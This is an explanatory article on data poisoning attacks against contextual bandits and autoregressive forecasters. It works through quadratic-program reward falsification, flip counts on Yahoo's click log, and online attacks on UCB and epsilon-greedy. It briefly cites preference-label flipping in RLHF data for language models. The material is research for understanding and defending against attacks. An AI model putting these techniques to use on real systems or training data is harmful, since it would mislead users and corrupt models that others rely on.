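# Data poisoning of contextual bandits and autoregressive models

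## What are contextual bandits, autoregressive models and data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort items such as emails or photographs into categories. Contextual bandits and autoregressive models raise problems of their own. A contextual bandit, such as the software that picks the lead story on a news site, learns from the results of its own past choices. An autoregressive model, common in forecasting, predicts the next value of a sequence from the values before it.

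### Contextual bandits

The standard example comes from Yahoo. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of a front-page story as a game played in rounds, one round per visit:

1. The site receives a context $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers that describe the visitor (age, location, past reading and so on).
2. The algorithm picks one of $K$ articles. Each article is an "arm", a word borrowed from slot machines.
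3. The site records a reward $r_t$ for that article: 1 if the visitor clicks, 0 if not.

The algorithm learns only whether the visitor clicked on the article it showed, not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is the main difference from ordinary prediction, where a forecast of rain has no effect on which days enter the weather records. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018), a bandit's log is skewed towards the articles its current algorithm tends to show. If a good article happens to get few clicks at first, the algorithm may stop showing it and so collect no new data to correct the mistake. The algorithm therefore has to divide its rounds between exploitation (showing what looks best) and exploration (showing something less promising to learn about it).

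Most of the attacks on contextual bandits assume a linear model. Each arm $a$ has an unknown coefficient vector $\theta_a$, and the expected reward of showing it to a visitor with context $x$ is the weighted sum $x^\top\theta_a$. The algorithm estimates the coefficients of each arm separately, by ridge regression on the rounds in which it chose that arm. Stack the contexts of those rounds as the rows of a matrix $X_a$ and the rewards in a vector $y_a$. The estimate is

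$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1}X_a^\top y_a, \qquad V_a = X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, equal to 1 in the Yahoo paper. This is least squares with a pull towards zero, and the pull is strongest where data are scarce.

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, then picks the arm with the highest score:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( x_t^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top V_a^{-1}x_t} \right).$$

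The first term is the estimated reward. The second is the exploration bonus, which is large when the algorithm has seldom shown the arm to visitors like this one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Li and colleagues show that when $\alpha$ is about 2.36, the true expected reward lies within one bonus of the estimate with 95 per cent probability. The score is therefore an upper confidence bound, the "UCB" in the algorithm's name. They add that this value can be too cautious in practice and that a site may earn more by tuning it.

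In a simple example of the rule, the only feature always equals 1 and $\lambda = \alpha = 1$. The site has shown article A 99 times and counted 10 clicks, so $V_A = 100$, the estimate is 0.10 and the bonus is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.10$. It has shown article B 3 times with no clicks, so $V_B = 4$, the estimate is 0 and the bonus is 0.50. LinUCB shows B, whose score is 0.50 against A's 0.20. If nobody clicks, B's bonus shrinks with each display, and after 22 more it falls below 0.20 and LinUCB switches to A. Rewards enter only the estimate, while the bonus depends only on the contexts in which the arm was shown. This matters to an attacker who can falsify only rewards or only contexts, because false rewards cannot directly change the bonus.

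The usual yardstick for a bandit is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the arm with the highest expected reward in round $t$. Good algorithms for the linear model keep regret growing at about the square root of $T$, logarithmic factors aside. A regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds would then become roughly 1,000 after a million, a loss of 0.1 per cent of a click per round where it had been 1 per cent. An attacker who gets a clearly inferior arm chosen in nearly every round undoes this, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

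Li and colleagues tested a contextual bandit on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. It got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit that ignores context, and its lead was wider when data were scarcer.

### Autoregressive models

A linear autoregressive model of order $d$ predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last $d$ values:

$$\hat z_t = \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \phi_2 z_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_d z_{t-d}.$$

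The weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ usually come from a least-squares fit to a past series. Each past value appears in that fit once as the target and up to $d$ times as a predictor of later values.

In recursive forecasting, a forecaster predicts more than one step ahead by feeding the model's own predictions back into it. Suppose a shop records daily demand as the difference from its usual level, and uses an order-2 model with weights 0.5 on the previous day and −0.6 on the day before that. Demand was 1 above usual on Monday and 2 above on Tuesday.

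| Day | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | observed |
| Tuesday | 2 | observed |
| Wednesday | 0.4 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 |
| Thursday | −1 | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 |
| Friday | −0.74 | 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 |

Friday's figure is calculated entirely from two earlier forecasts. But all the week's forecasts ultimately depend on two observed numbers and two weights, so anyone who can change any of these four values can change every forecast in the table.

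A language model is autoregressive over tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, software draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, which is a form of recursive forecasting.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. Both editions classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

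Data poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, is a training-time attack in which the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples, changing what the model learns. A deployment-time attack instead changes the inputs the model receives without changing the model, as when researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a vision system misread them.

Some papers use the term "data poisoning" more loosely. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies a forecaster whose model is fixed and known, and an adversary with limited influence over the initial values fed into it. In the shop example, the adversary could alter the Monday and Tuesday values but not the weights. Despite the paper's title, this is a deployment-time attack under the NIST definitions. The distinction matters because restoring the true inputs immediately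 corrects a forecast from a fixed model, while a model fitted to false data stays wrong until somebody refits it.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only the labels of training samples, attacks that change only the inputs, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole samples. In a bandit's log, rewards correspond closely to labels, contexts to inputs, and complete records to whole samples. The log also records the arm that the algorithm chose, which has no counterpart in a classifier's training set.

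Training and deployment are also harder to separate with a bandit. Each visit to the news site uses the model and becomes training data once the click is logged. An attacker may therefore need only to visit the site, without access to a laboratory or a stored dataset. The documented real-world attacks that Vassilev and colleagues collect worked in this way. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware classifier of the service VirusTotal all kept updating on what outsiders sent them, and the attackers relied on this.

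This is why work on bandits separates offline from online attacks. An offline attack changes stored data before the learner next updates or is deployed. Ma and colleagues note that many sites update their policy only every few hours or overnight, which gives someone with access to the log time to edit the day's records after seeing all of them. An online attack proceeds round by round while the learner runs. The attacker must commit to each change before the next visitor arrives, and the learner's response to one change affects what the attacker can tamper with in the next round.

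Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the form of the model and its settings. For a bandit, this also includes the environment, above all the true average reward of each arm. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows which algorithm a site runs but not its current estimates. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make them to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. A system that survives a white-box attack is at less risk from a weaker attacker. However, an attack that works with full knowledge may not be feasible for a real attacker.

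The NIST scheme classifies attacks by goal. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance until the model is useless. An integrity attack makes the model produce specific outputs the attacker wants, often while it otherwise performs normally. Making a bandit choose a target arm and pulling a forecast towards a chosen series are both integrity attacks. The third goal, extracting private information, is a separate subject.

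### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoner does not set the model's coefficients directly. The attacker changes the data, the learner fits the changed data in its usual way, and only the result of that fit matters. Write $D$ for the clean data and $\Delta$ for the change. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \text{cost}(\Delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat\theta(\Delta)\ \text{meets the attacker's goal},$$

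$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\Delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta;\, D+\Delta).$$

The second line is the learner's training, which is nested inside the attacker's search, so the literature calls the problem bilevel optimisation. Some attackers reverse the outer problem by fixing a budget for $\Delta$ and maximising the harm within it. Vassilev and colleagues list, among other examples, an attack on regression that chooses poisoned samples to maximise the mean squared error.

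The two articles from earlier show why the attacker cannot skip the inner level. Changing one recorded non-click on B to a click raises B's estimate from 0 to 0.25. The same change on A raises its estimate only from 0.10 to 0.11, because 99 real observations also count toward it. The attacker therefore has to work out the refit to know how much a false record will change the estimate.

How hard this is depends on the learner. Ridge regression has an exact formula for its estimate, which is linear in the rewards. An attacker who alters only rewards can therefore replace the inner problem with this formula and solve a single, well-behaved optimisation problem. Ma and colleagues use this method to compute how to falsify rewards at a news site. A neural network has no such formula, and evaluating one candidate $\Delta$ exactly would take a complete training run, so attackers approximate. They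 may compute the poison against a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one, or they may flip labels without optimising, which can require a large share of poisoned samples.

Two borderline cases of the definition have a different structure. If the forecaster is fixed, nothing is refitted, so the inner level disappears and the attacker only has to trace altered inputs through the recursion. If a bandit updates in every round, there is a long chain of fits, each of which influences the next choice of arm and therefore the next record. Attacking such a bandit seems more like controlling a system over time than editing a dataset.

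A claim that some learner "can be poisoned" therefore says little until it comes with four particulars:

- what the attacker controls (rewards, contexts, chosen arms, whole records or the values of a series), and whether the changes have limits, such as rewards that must stay at 0 or 1;
- what the attacker knows about the learner, its data and its environment;
- the goal, which may be one arm for one kind of visitor, one arm for everybody, or a forecast of a certain shape;
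- the cost, and the unit in which the attacker counts it.

The size of an attack depends on how it is measured. Changing one reward by 10 alters a hundredth as many records as changing a hundred rewards by 0.1 each. But its sum of squared changes, the measure that Ma and colleagues minimise, is a hundred times larger (100 against 1), and the sum of absolute changes is the same for both. For clicks the three measures agree, because every change is a flip between 0 and 1. In an online attack, the growth of the total change also matters. If it is sublinear in the number of rounds, the average change per round shrinks towards zero as the attack continues.

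## How do falsified past rewards make a contextual bandit choose the attacker's arm?

Ma and colleagues designed their 2018 attack for a news site that refits its model overnight. The attacker changes some of the logged rewards before the refit so that the site shows a particular article to a particular kind of visitor all the next day. In their example, the attacker wants readers from a certain political base to see a certain story.

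This is an offline, white-box integrity attack, so the attacker can work out which article the site will show after any edit. The attacker can change any logged reward by any amount, but not the contexts or the record of which article each visitor saw. The goal is to make the site choose a target arm $a^*$ in a target context $x^*$. Because the site keeps the same policy until its next update, a single successful edit determines what every visitor with context $x^*$ sees until then.

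### The attacker's optimisation problem

Write $u_a$ for the score that arm $a$ has for visitor $x^*$ before the attack, which is its estimated reward plus its exploration bonus. LinUCB uses the same constant $\alpha$ in every arm's bonus, but some related algorithms calculate a separate $\alpha_a$ for each arm. The attacker replaces the logged rewards $y_a$ with $y_a+\Delta_a$. With $X_a$ and $V_a$ as before, the score of arm $a$ after the refit is

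$$x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}X_a^\top(y_a+\Delta_a) + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x^*} \;=\; u_a + w_a^\top\Delta_a,\qquad w_a = X_aV_a^{-1}x^*.$$

Each entry of the vector $w_a$ is the influence of one past record of arm $a$ on the arm's score. If a record's influence is 0.02, raising its reward from 0 to 1 raises the arm's score for the target visitor by 0.02. The influences depend only on contexts, so the attacker can calculate all of them before deciding which rewards to change. Changing rewards does not affect the exploration bonus, which is part of $u_a$.

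The attacker then looks for the smallest change that puts the target arm ahead of every other arm by at least a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a \|\Delta_a\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad u_{a^*}+w_{a^*}^\top\Delta_{a^*}\ \ge\ \epsilon + u_a + w_a^\top\Delta_a\quad\text{for every } a\ne a^*.$$

The constraints are linear because each unknown change is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added together. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. If an algorithm gave a larger bonus to arms with erratic rewards, the attacker's edits would also change the bonus, and the constraints would no longer be linear.

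The attack requires the target arm to beat its rivals by a margin $\epsilon$. If the arm only had to score higher, there would be no smallest successful edit, because a slightly smaller one would always work. Ma and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.001 in most of their experiments. A larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards, but it would also leave the attacker some room for error, for instance if a few more visits enter the log after the attacker calculates the edit.

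When there is only one rival $a$, the program has a solution on paper. Write $g = \epsilon + u_a - u_{a^*}$ for the gap the attacker has to close. Then

$$\Delta_{a^*} = \frac{g\,w_{a^*}}{\|w_{a^*}\|^2+\|w_a\|^2},\qquad \Delta_a = -\frac{g\,w_a}{\|w_{a^*}\|^2+\|w_a\|^2},$$

and the sum of squared changes is $g^2/(\|w_{a^*}\|^2+\|w_a\|^2)$. The attacker changes each reward in proportion to its influence, raising the target and lowering the rival. With several rivals the solution has the same shape, except that the attacker leaves alone every rival whose score is already low enough.

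### A two-article example

A site has two articles, A and B, and describes each visitor with a single feature that always equals 1. It has shown each article three times. All three visitors who saw A clicked, and none of those who saw B did. With $\lambda = 1$, $V = 3 + 1 = 4$ for both articles, so the estimates are 0.75 for A and 0 for B. The bonuses are equal because the site has shown both articles equally often, so it will show A to the next visitor.

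An attacker who wants the bandit to choose B must close a gap of 0.75. Each record has an influence of 1/4 on its own article's score, so $\|w\|^2 = 3/16$ for each article, and the formula gives a change of $0.75 \times 0.25 \div 0.375 = 0.5$ for every reward. Lowering A's three rewards by 0.5 and raising B's three by 0.5 puts both estimates at 0.375, so changing all six by slightly more than 0.5 makes the bandit choose B.

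| Log | A's rewards | B's rewards | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum of squared changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| All six moved by 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Only B's moved, by 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Four flipped | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |

Spreading the change over both articles halves the cost compared with promoting B alone. With a longer log of the same kind, the attacker would still have to move each reward by just over 0.5. For example, if the site had shown each article 300 times, with a click every time for A and never for B, the attacker would have to move all 600 rewards by that amount. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of records.

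Clicks are recorded as 0 or 1, however, so the attacker can only flip a reward from one to the other. Each flip narrows the gap by 0.25. Three flips produce a tie, so the attacker needs four, which is two-thirds of the log.

Ma and colleagues treat the yes-or-no version as a combinatorial problem and solve it approximately. They let the falsified rewards take any value between 0 and 1, solve the quadratic program, and then round rewards above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. They try 10,000 thresholds and keep the one that needs the fewest flips to make the bandit choose the target arm. This method can flip more rewards than necessary. In the two-article example, the program leaves A's rewards just below 0.5 and B's just above. A threshold between the two values flips all six rewards, and any other threshold makes all six equal, which is a tie. The method never finds the four-flip solution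 because it treats records with identical contexts and rewards the same way.

For a single target context, the attacker can also find the smallest number of flips exactly, using only sorting. Each flip changes one arm's score by a known amount, so the attacker ranks the useful flips on each arm from largest effect to smallest. For every possible number of flips on the target arm, the attacker counts how many more are needed on each rival arm for the target arm to score highest, then picks the smallest total.

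The problem becomes hard when the attacker has to account for several effects of each flip. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who flips stored human judgements about which of two answers is better, which developers use to train language models. In their simplified model, each flip shifts the training by a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a chosen total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. An attacker trying to mislead a news site about many kinds of visitor at once would face a similar difficulty, because one false click can raise an article's score for one visitor and lower it for another.

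Without the yes-or-no restriction, the attacker can easily target several contexts. Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker can repeat the constraints for each context, provided the list is finite and not too long.

### Tests on simulated data and on Yahoo's log

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB that calculates $\alpha_a$ from the contexts in each arm's records. Their simulation had five arms, ten features and a log of 1,000 records. In each of 100 trials, they drew new arms, a new log and a new target context at random, then chose the arm with the lowest score as the target arm. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials.

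That result was to be expected. An attacker with full knowledge who finds a solution to the program has, by construction, found an edit that works. The more informative result is the cost, which Ma and colleagues measure with an effort ratio:

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|y\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of squared changes}}{\text{sum of squared true rewards}}}.$$

The median ratio was 0.26. The paper says this means the attacker has to manipulate about 26 per cent of the rewards, which is wrong because the ratio compares the lengths of two vectors and does not count records. Raising every reward by 26 per cent would alter the whole log and also give a ratio of 0.26. In the two-article example, the ratio is 0.71 when all six rewards move by 0.5, and 1.15 when four of the six flip. The quadratic program tends to alter very many records slightly, because squaring penalizes one large change more than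 several small ones.

In one trial, the five arms scored 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack, so the bandit would have picked arm 3. The attacker's target was arm 2. The attack raised arm 2 to 0.605 and lowered arm 3 to 0.604. It also lowered arm 5, but left arms 1 and 4 alone because they were already below 0.605. In arm 3's records, the attacker cut the rewards from contexts that resembled $x^*$ and increased some from contexts that pointed in the opposite direction. Both changes lower arm 3's estimate for $x^*$, because in a linear model, raising the reward for an opposite context lowers the prediction for $x^*$.

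The second test used real clicks from about three hours of Yahoo's front page on the morning of 1 May 2009, when the pool of 20 articles did not change. Six features described each visitor. Ma and colleagues gave the attacker a log of 8,000 visits and used 163,667 other visits as test data. They attacked three contexts: the most common one in the test data, one of medium frequency and one that occurred only once. The target was again the article with the lowest score for that visitor. All three attacks succeeded.

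| Target context | Test visits with this context | Rewards flipped | Share of the log | Effort ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 0.572 |
| Middling | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.189 |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.275 |

Given how the rounding works, these flip counts are upper limits, and a better search might find cheaper attacks.

Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click, and the attacker left the other 19 articles alone. This is probably because most logged rewards were already 0 and could not be lowered, and because raising the target's rewards improves its position against all 19 rivals at once, while lowering a rival's rewards helps against only that rival. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) makes the second point about sellers who buy five-star reviews for their own products.

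For yes-or-no rewards, the effort ratio is the square root of the number of flips divided by the square root of the number of true clicks, so all three rows of the table imply about 250 true clicks in the 8,000 visits. The 82 false clicks are 1 per cent of the records but about a third of the number of true clicks, and they all belong to one article. If the 20 articles were shown equally often, each had about 400 displays and a dozen true clicks. The attack would then have raised the target article's click rate from around 3 per cent to around 23 per cent, which an editor would notice in any table of click rates. Nine false clicks would have raised it to about 5 per cent, which an editor could attribute to a good headline.

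The cost also depends on how the log came about. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, OFUL had not chosen the arms in the log itself. A separate random rule had done so, and it left wide gaps between the scores. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, applied the same kind of program to bandits that ignore context, and let each algorithm produce its own log of 1,000 rounds before the attack. They tested three algorithms with five arms:

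- UCB, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, as LinUCB does to its estimates. The effort ratio stayed below 2 per cent.
- Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the highest. The ratio stayed below 5 per cent.
- Epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks one at random. The ratio stayed below 10 per cent.

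The attacks succeeded in all 1,000 trials. Two of the algorithms choose partly at random, so no edit can guarantee that they pick the target arm next. For these, success means that the target arm has a high probability of being picked.

UCB's low figure probably has to do with how its scores develop. UCB plays the arm with the highest score, and playing it shrinks that arm's bonus until its score falls back to the level of the others. After 1,000 rounds, this careful exploration has left the scores nearly level, so a small change to the past rewards can give any arm the highest score, including the one the attacker wants.

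### When no change to the rewards is enough

Since the attacker can change the estimates but not the bonuses, there are contexts for which the attack cannot work. Ma and colleagues identify them exactly. The attacker cannot put the target arm ahead by the margin for context $x$ if and only if some rival $a$ meets both of these conditions:

1. $X_{a^*}x = 0$ and $X_a x = 0$. Every context in the records of the target arm and of the rival is at right angles to $x$.
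2. $\alpha_{a^*}\sqrt{x^\top V_{a^*}^{-1}x} \;<\; \epsilon + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}$. The target's bonus does not exceed the rival's by the margin.

Under the first condition, the records contain no information about visitors like $x$. If $X_a x = 0$, then $V_a x = (X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I)x = \lambda x$, so $V_a^{-1}x = x/\lambda$ and the influence vector $w_a = X_a x/\lambda$ is zero. The estimated reward for $x$ is then 0 regardless of the rewards the attacker writes into the log, and which arm scores higher depends only on the two bonuses.

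In all other cases, the attacker can succeed if rewards can take any value. If the target arm has at least one record with non-zero influence, the attacker can change that record's reward enough to raise the target above every rival. If the target has no such record, the attacker can still lower any rival that has one. Any rival without one must fail the second condition, so the target already beats it on the bonus.

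For LinUCB the second condition is redundant. All its arms share the same $\alpha$, so two arms without relevant records have equal bonuses and the target can never lead by a positive margin. OFUL has a different $\alpha_a$ for each arm, and Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example that has four arms and three features. The target, arm 4, has one past context, $(2, 0, 0)$, and arm 1 also has one, $(1, 0, 0)$. For any visitor whose first feature is zero, both arms' estimates stay at 0. Arm 4 has the slightly larger $\alpha_a$, and its lead in the bonus grows with the length of the visitor's context vector. With their settings, the lead reaches the required margin of 1 only for vectors longer than about 5.8. Shorter vectors with a zero first feature form a disc of contexts for which the attacker cannot give arm 4 that margin.

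They then give arm 1 one more record, with context $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The attacker can now lower arm 1's score for any visitor with a non-zero third feature, so the disc of safe contexts shrinks to a line segment. But the segment extends further than the disc did, to a length of about 7.8, because the extra record also increases arm 1's $\alpha_a$. A few contexts that were open to attack are therefore now safe, even though more data generally exposes more contexts.

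These distinctions hardly matter on a busy site. Ma and colleagues note that logs are usually varied enough for an attacker to target any context except the zero vector. Many sites also include a constant feature equal to 1 in every context. If the other features are never negative, no two contexts can be orthogonal, so any records an arm has are relevant to every visitor. The same is true of bandits without context, because every past reward for an arm counts towards its average. Liu and Shroff prove that their optimization program for attacking UCB and epsilon-greedy always has a solution.

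The theorem assumes that the attacker can write any number into the log. If rewards must be 0 or 1, a brand-new article can be impossible to beat. Take LinUCB with the cautious setting $\alpha = 2.36$, one constant feature and $\lambda = 1$. An article with no displays scores $0 + 2.36 = 2.36$. The attacker's article has 99 displays, so its bonus is 0.236. Even if the attacker marks every display as a click, the article's estimated reward is only 0.99, and its score is 1.23. An attacker who could log a reward of 2.2 for each display would win. Checking that rewards are 0 or 1 therefore rules out some attacks, though it did not prevent any of the three on Yahoo's log.

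Each arm also has its own coefficients, so a false reward for one article doesn't affect the estimate for another. In some bandits, all arms share one coefficient vector and differ only in their features. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) prove in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that an attacker cannot make such a bandit favor some target arms if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because false rewards that lower the estimate for one rival arm raise it for another.

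An attacker can also falsify the formula that computes the rewards. Some developers use bandits to find the best of several image generators. Each arm is a generator, and a reward model, often one with public weights, scores stored images from it. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, consider an attacker who knows the stored images and slightly changes the reward model's weights before the bandit runs. If the model is linear, every arm's score is linear in the changed weights, and finding the smallest change is again a quadratic program with linear constraints.

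This attacker may want to choose the arm in all $T$ rounds, which requires $(T-K)(K-1)$ constraints for $K$ arms, compared with $K-1$ for a single context at a news site. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a solution almost surely exists when the images have more dimensions than constraints, and that under stronger assumptions the required change shrinks roughly with the square root of the dimension. Random changes to the weights had no effect, even when they were larger.

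Shuffling part of the stored images before the run substantially reduced the attack's success, because the attacker had tuned the weights to a particular order. Shuffling would not help the news site, because ridge regression gives the same estimate whatever order the records are in.

### Side effects on other visitors

The attacker aims the false clicks at one kind of visitor, but the bandit is refit on them, so its choices for other visitors can also change. Ma and colleagues measure this side effect as the share of visits for which the attack changes the bandit's choice of arm. In the Yahoo test, the share was 0.54 when the attack targeted the most common context, 0.075 for one of medium frequency and 0.50 for the rarest.

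These numbers are large relative to the goal. The rarest context occurred once in the test data, and redirecting that one visit changed the article for about 82,000 others. Ma and colleagues call the effect of the middling attack extremely small, but that attack changed roughly 12,000 visits in order to redirect 106. This may suit an attacker who wants to show an article to as many people as possible, but it is a problem for one who wants to mislead a small group without anyone else noticing.

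Multiplying a context by a positive number multiplies every arm's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so an attack affects whole directions in the space of contexts. How many other visitors it affects depends on how many have contexts in directions similar to that of $x^*$. With two features, many contexts are close to the target, and in simulations the attack changed the choice for a median of 22 to 32 per cent of contexts. This share did not grow with the number of arms. When Ma and colleagues kept five arms and increased the number of features, the median fell from 43.5 per cent to 9.0 and then to 3.5. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a change tailored to one has little effect on the other.

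An attack is therefore hardest to spot from its side effects on sites that describe their visitors in great detail. Yahoo uses only six features, which may be why two of the three attacks changed the article for half of the test visits.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a defender could use side effects to detect an attack, but they do not build a detector. A sudden change in what half the audience sees is visible, but a bandit's choices are supposed to change after an update, particularly on a news site, so the defender needs to know roughly how large a normal change is. A defender could also examine the rewards themselves. For bandits without context, *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang) finds that a test of homogeneity, which checks whether an arm's rewards are consistent with one another, easily detects most existing attacks of this type.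 The comparison is harder with contexts because unaltered rewards also differ from one kind of visitor to another.

The attack can also wear off as new rewards arrive. The program finds the smallest edit that controls the next policy, without accounting for the update after that. In the two-article example, the attacker has raised B's estimate to just over 0.375, and the site starts to show B. If the next visitor does not click, B's estimate falls to $1.5/5 = 0.30$ and its bonus shrinks too, so A leads again at the next update. On the Yahoo site, too, real visitors would soon have supplied unfalsified click data for the promoted article.

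An attacker with lasting access can edit the log again every night. If the attacker can't return, the original change has to be large enough that the genuine feedback that follows doesn't undo it, and Zeng and colleagues calculate how many fake records that takes. An attacker could also stay between the site and its visitors and falsify each reward as it arrives.

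## Why can an attacker steer a bandit that is still learning at little cost?

In each round of an online reward attack, the bandit picks an arm, the attacker sees the choice and the true reward, and the bandit learns from whatever reward the attacker passes on. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) developed the first such attacks, for bandits that ignore context, in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. They point out that large sites choose arms, collect rewards and update policies in separate systems. An intruder could therefore alter rewards when the site matches them to the chosen arms or sends them to the learner.

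The attacker wants the bandit to pick the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. The cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. In the offline example with two articles, a log a hundred times longer required a sum a hundred times larger. In an online attack, the sum can grow much more slowly, because the attacker interferes before the bandit has collected much unaltered evidence about the other arms.

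### A false world in which the target arm is best

The simplest attack that Jun and colleagues describe assumes that the attacker knows the true average reward of every arm. Suppose the target arm pays 0.5 on average and its only rival pays 0.6. Whenever the bandit picks the rival, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward. Whenever it picks the target, the attacker does nothing. The attack then works as follows:

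1. The bandit receives the rewards of a false world in which the rival pays 0.4 and the target 0.5. Nothing in these rewards distinguishes it from a real world with the same averages, so the bandit's regret guarantee holds there too.
2. In the false world, the bandit loses at least $g$ in expected reward each time it picks a rival, where $g$ is the smallest gap between the target and any other arm.
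3. If $N$ is the expected number of rounds in which the bandit picks a rival, its regret $R(T)$ in the false world is at least $gN$. Therefore $N \le R(T)/g$.
4. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds. If no single change is larger than $c$, the expected total cost is at most $c\,R(T)/g$.

With a regret of 500 over a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, the bandit picks the rival at most 5,000 times. The attacker therefore interferes in at most 0.5 per cent of the rounds, and at 0.2 each time the total cost is at most 1,000. If regret grows with the square root of $T$, four million rounds would at most double the number of interventions, and their share of the rounds would halve. For many algorithms for bandits without context, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and so does the cost of the attack.

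The regret discussed so far is measured in the false world. In the real world, the bandit spends at least 995,000 rounds picking an arm that is worse by 0.1, and loses about 100,000 in reward.

A bandit with lower regret takes less tampering to steer, because it is quicker to stop choosing arms other than the attacker's target. An attacker could not steer a bandit that picked arms at random, but that bandit would also learn nothing.

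The attacker could create the same gap by adding 0.2 to the target's rewards. But a successful attack makes the bandit pick the target almost every time, so the attacker would have to add 0.2 in at least 995,000 rounds, for a total change of at least 199,000. In the offline attack on Yahoo's log, raising the target's rewards required a smaller change, because the attacker edited a fixed set of records and did not have to alter rewards in future rounds.

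### Attacks that do not need the true averages

A real attacker would rarely know the true average rewards. Jun and colleagues show that subtracting a guessed constant from every rival's reward works only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between a rival's average and the target's. If the guess is too low, at least one rival still has a higher average than the target, while too high a guess changes the rewards more than necessary. But the attacker sees the rewards before altering them and can use them to estimate the averages.

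Their attack on epsilon-greedy uses an error margin for an average of $N$ rewards:

$$\beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level of the rewards, $K$ the number of arms and $\delta$ the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every honest average stays within this margin of its true value in every round. When the bandit picks a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put the rival's recorded average $2\beta$ below the target's, with $N$ the number of times the bandit has picked the target so far. The target's average can later drift down, but by less than $2\beta$, so the rival stays behind until the bandit next tries it.

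With two arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the required lead is about 0.11 after 100 picks of the target and 0.014 after 10,000. The attack therefore needs less manipulation as the attacker learns.

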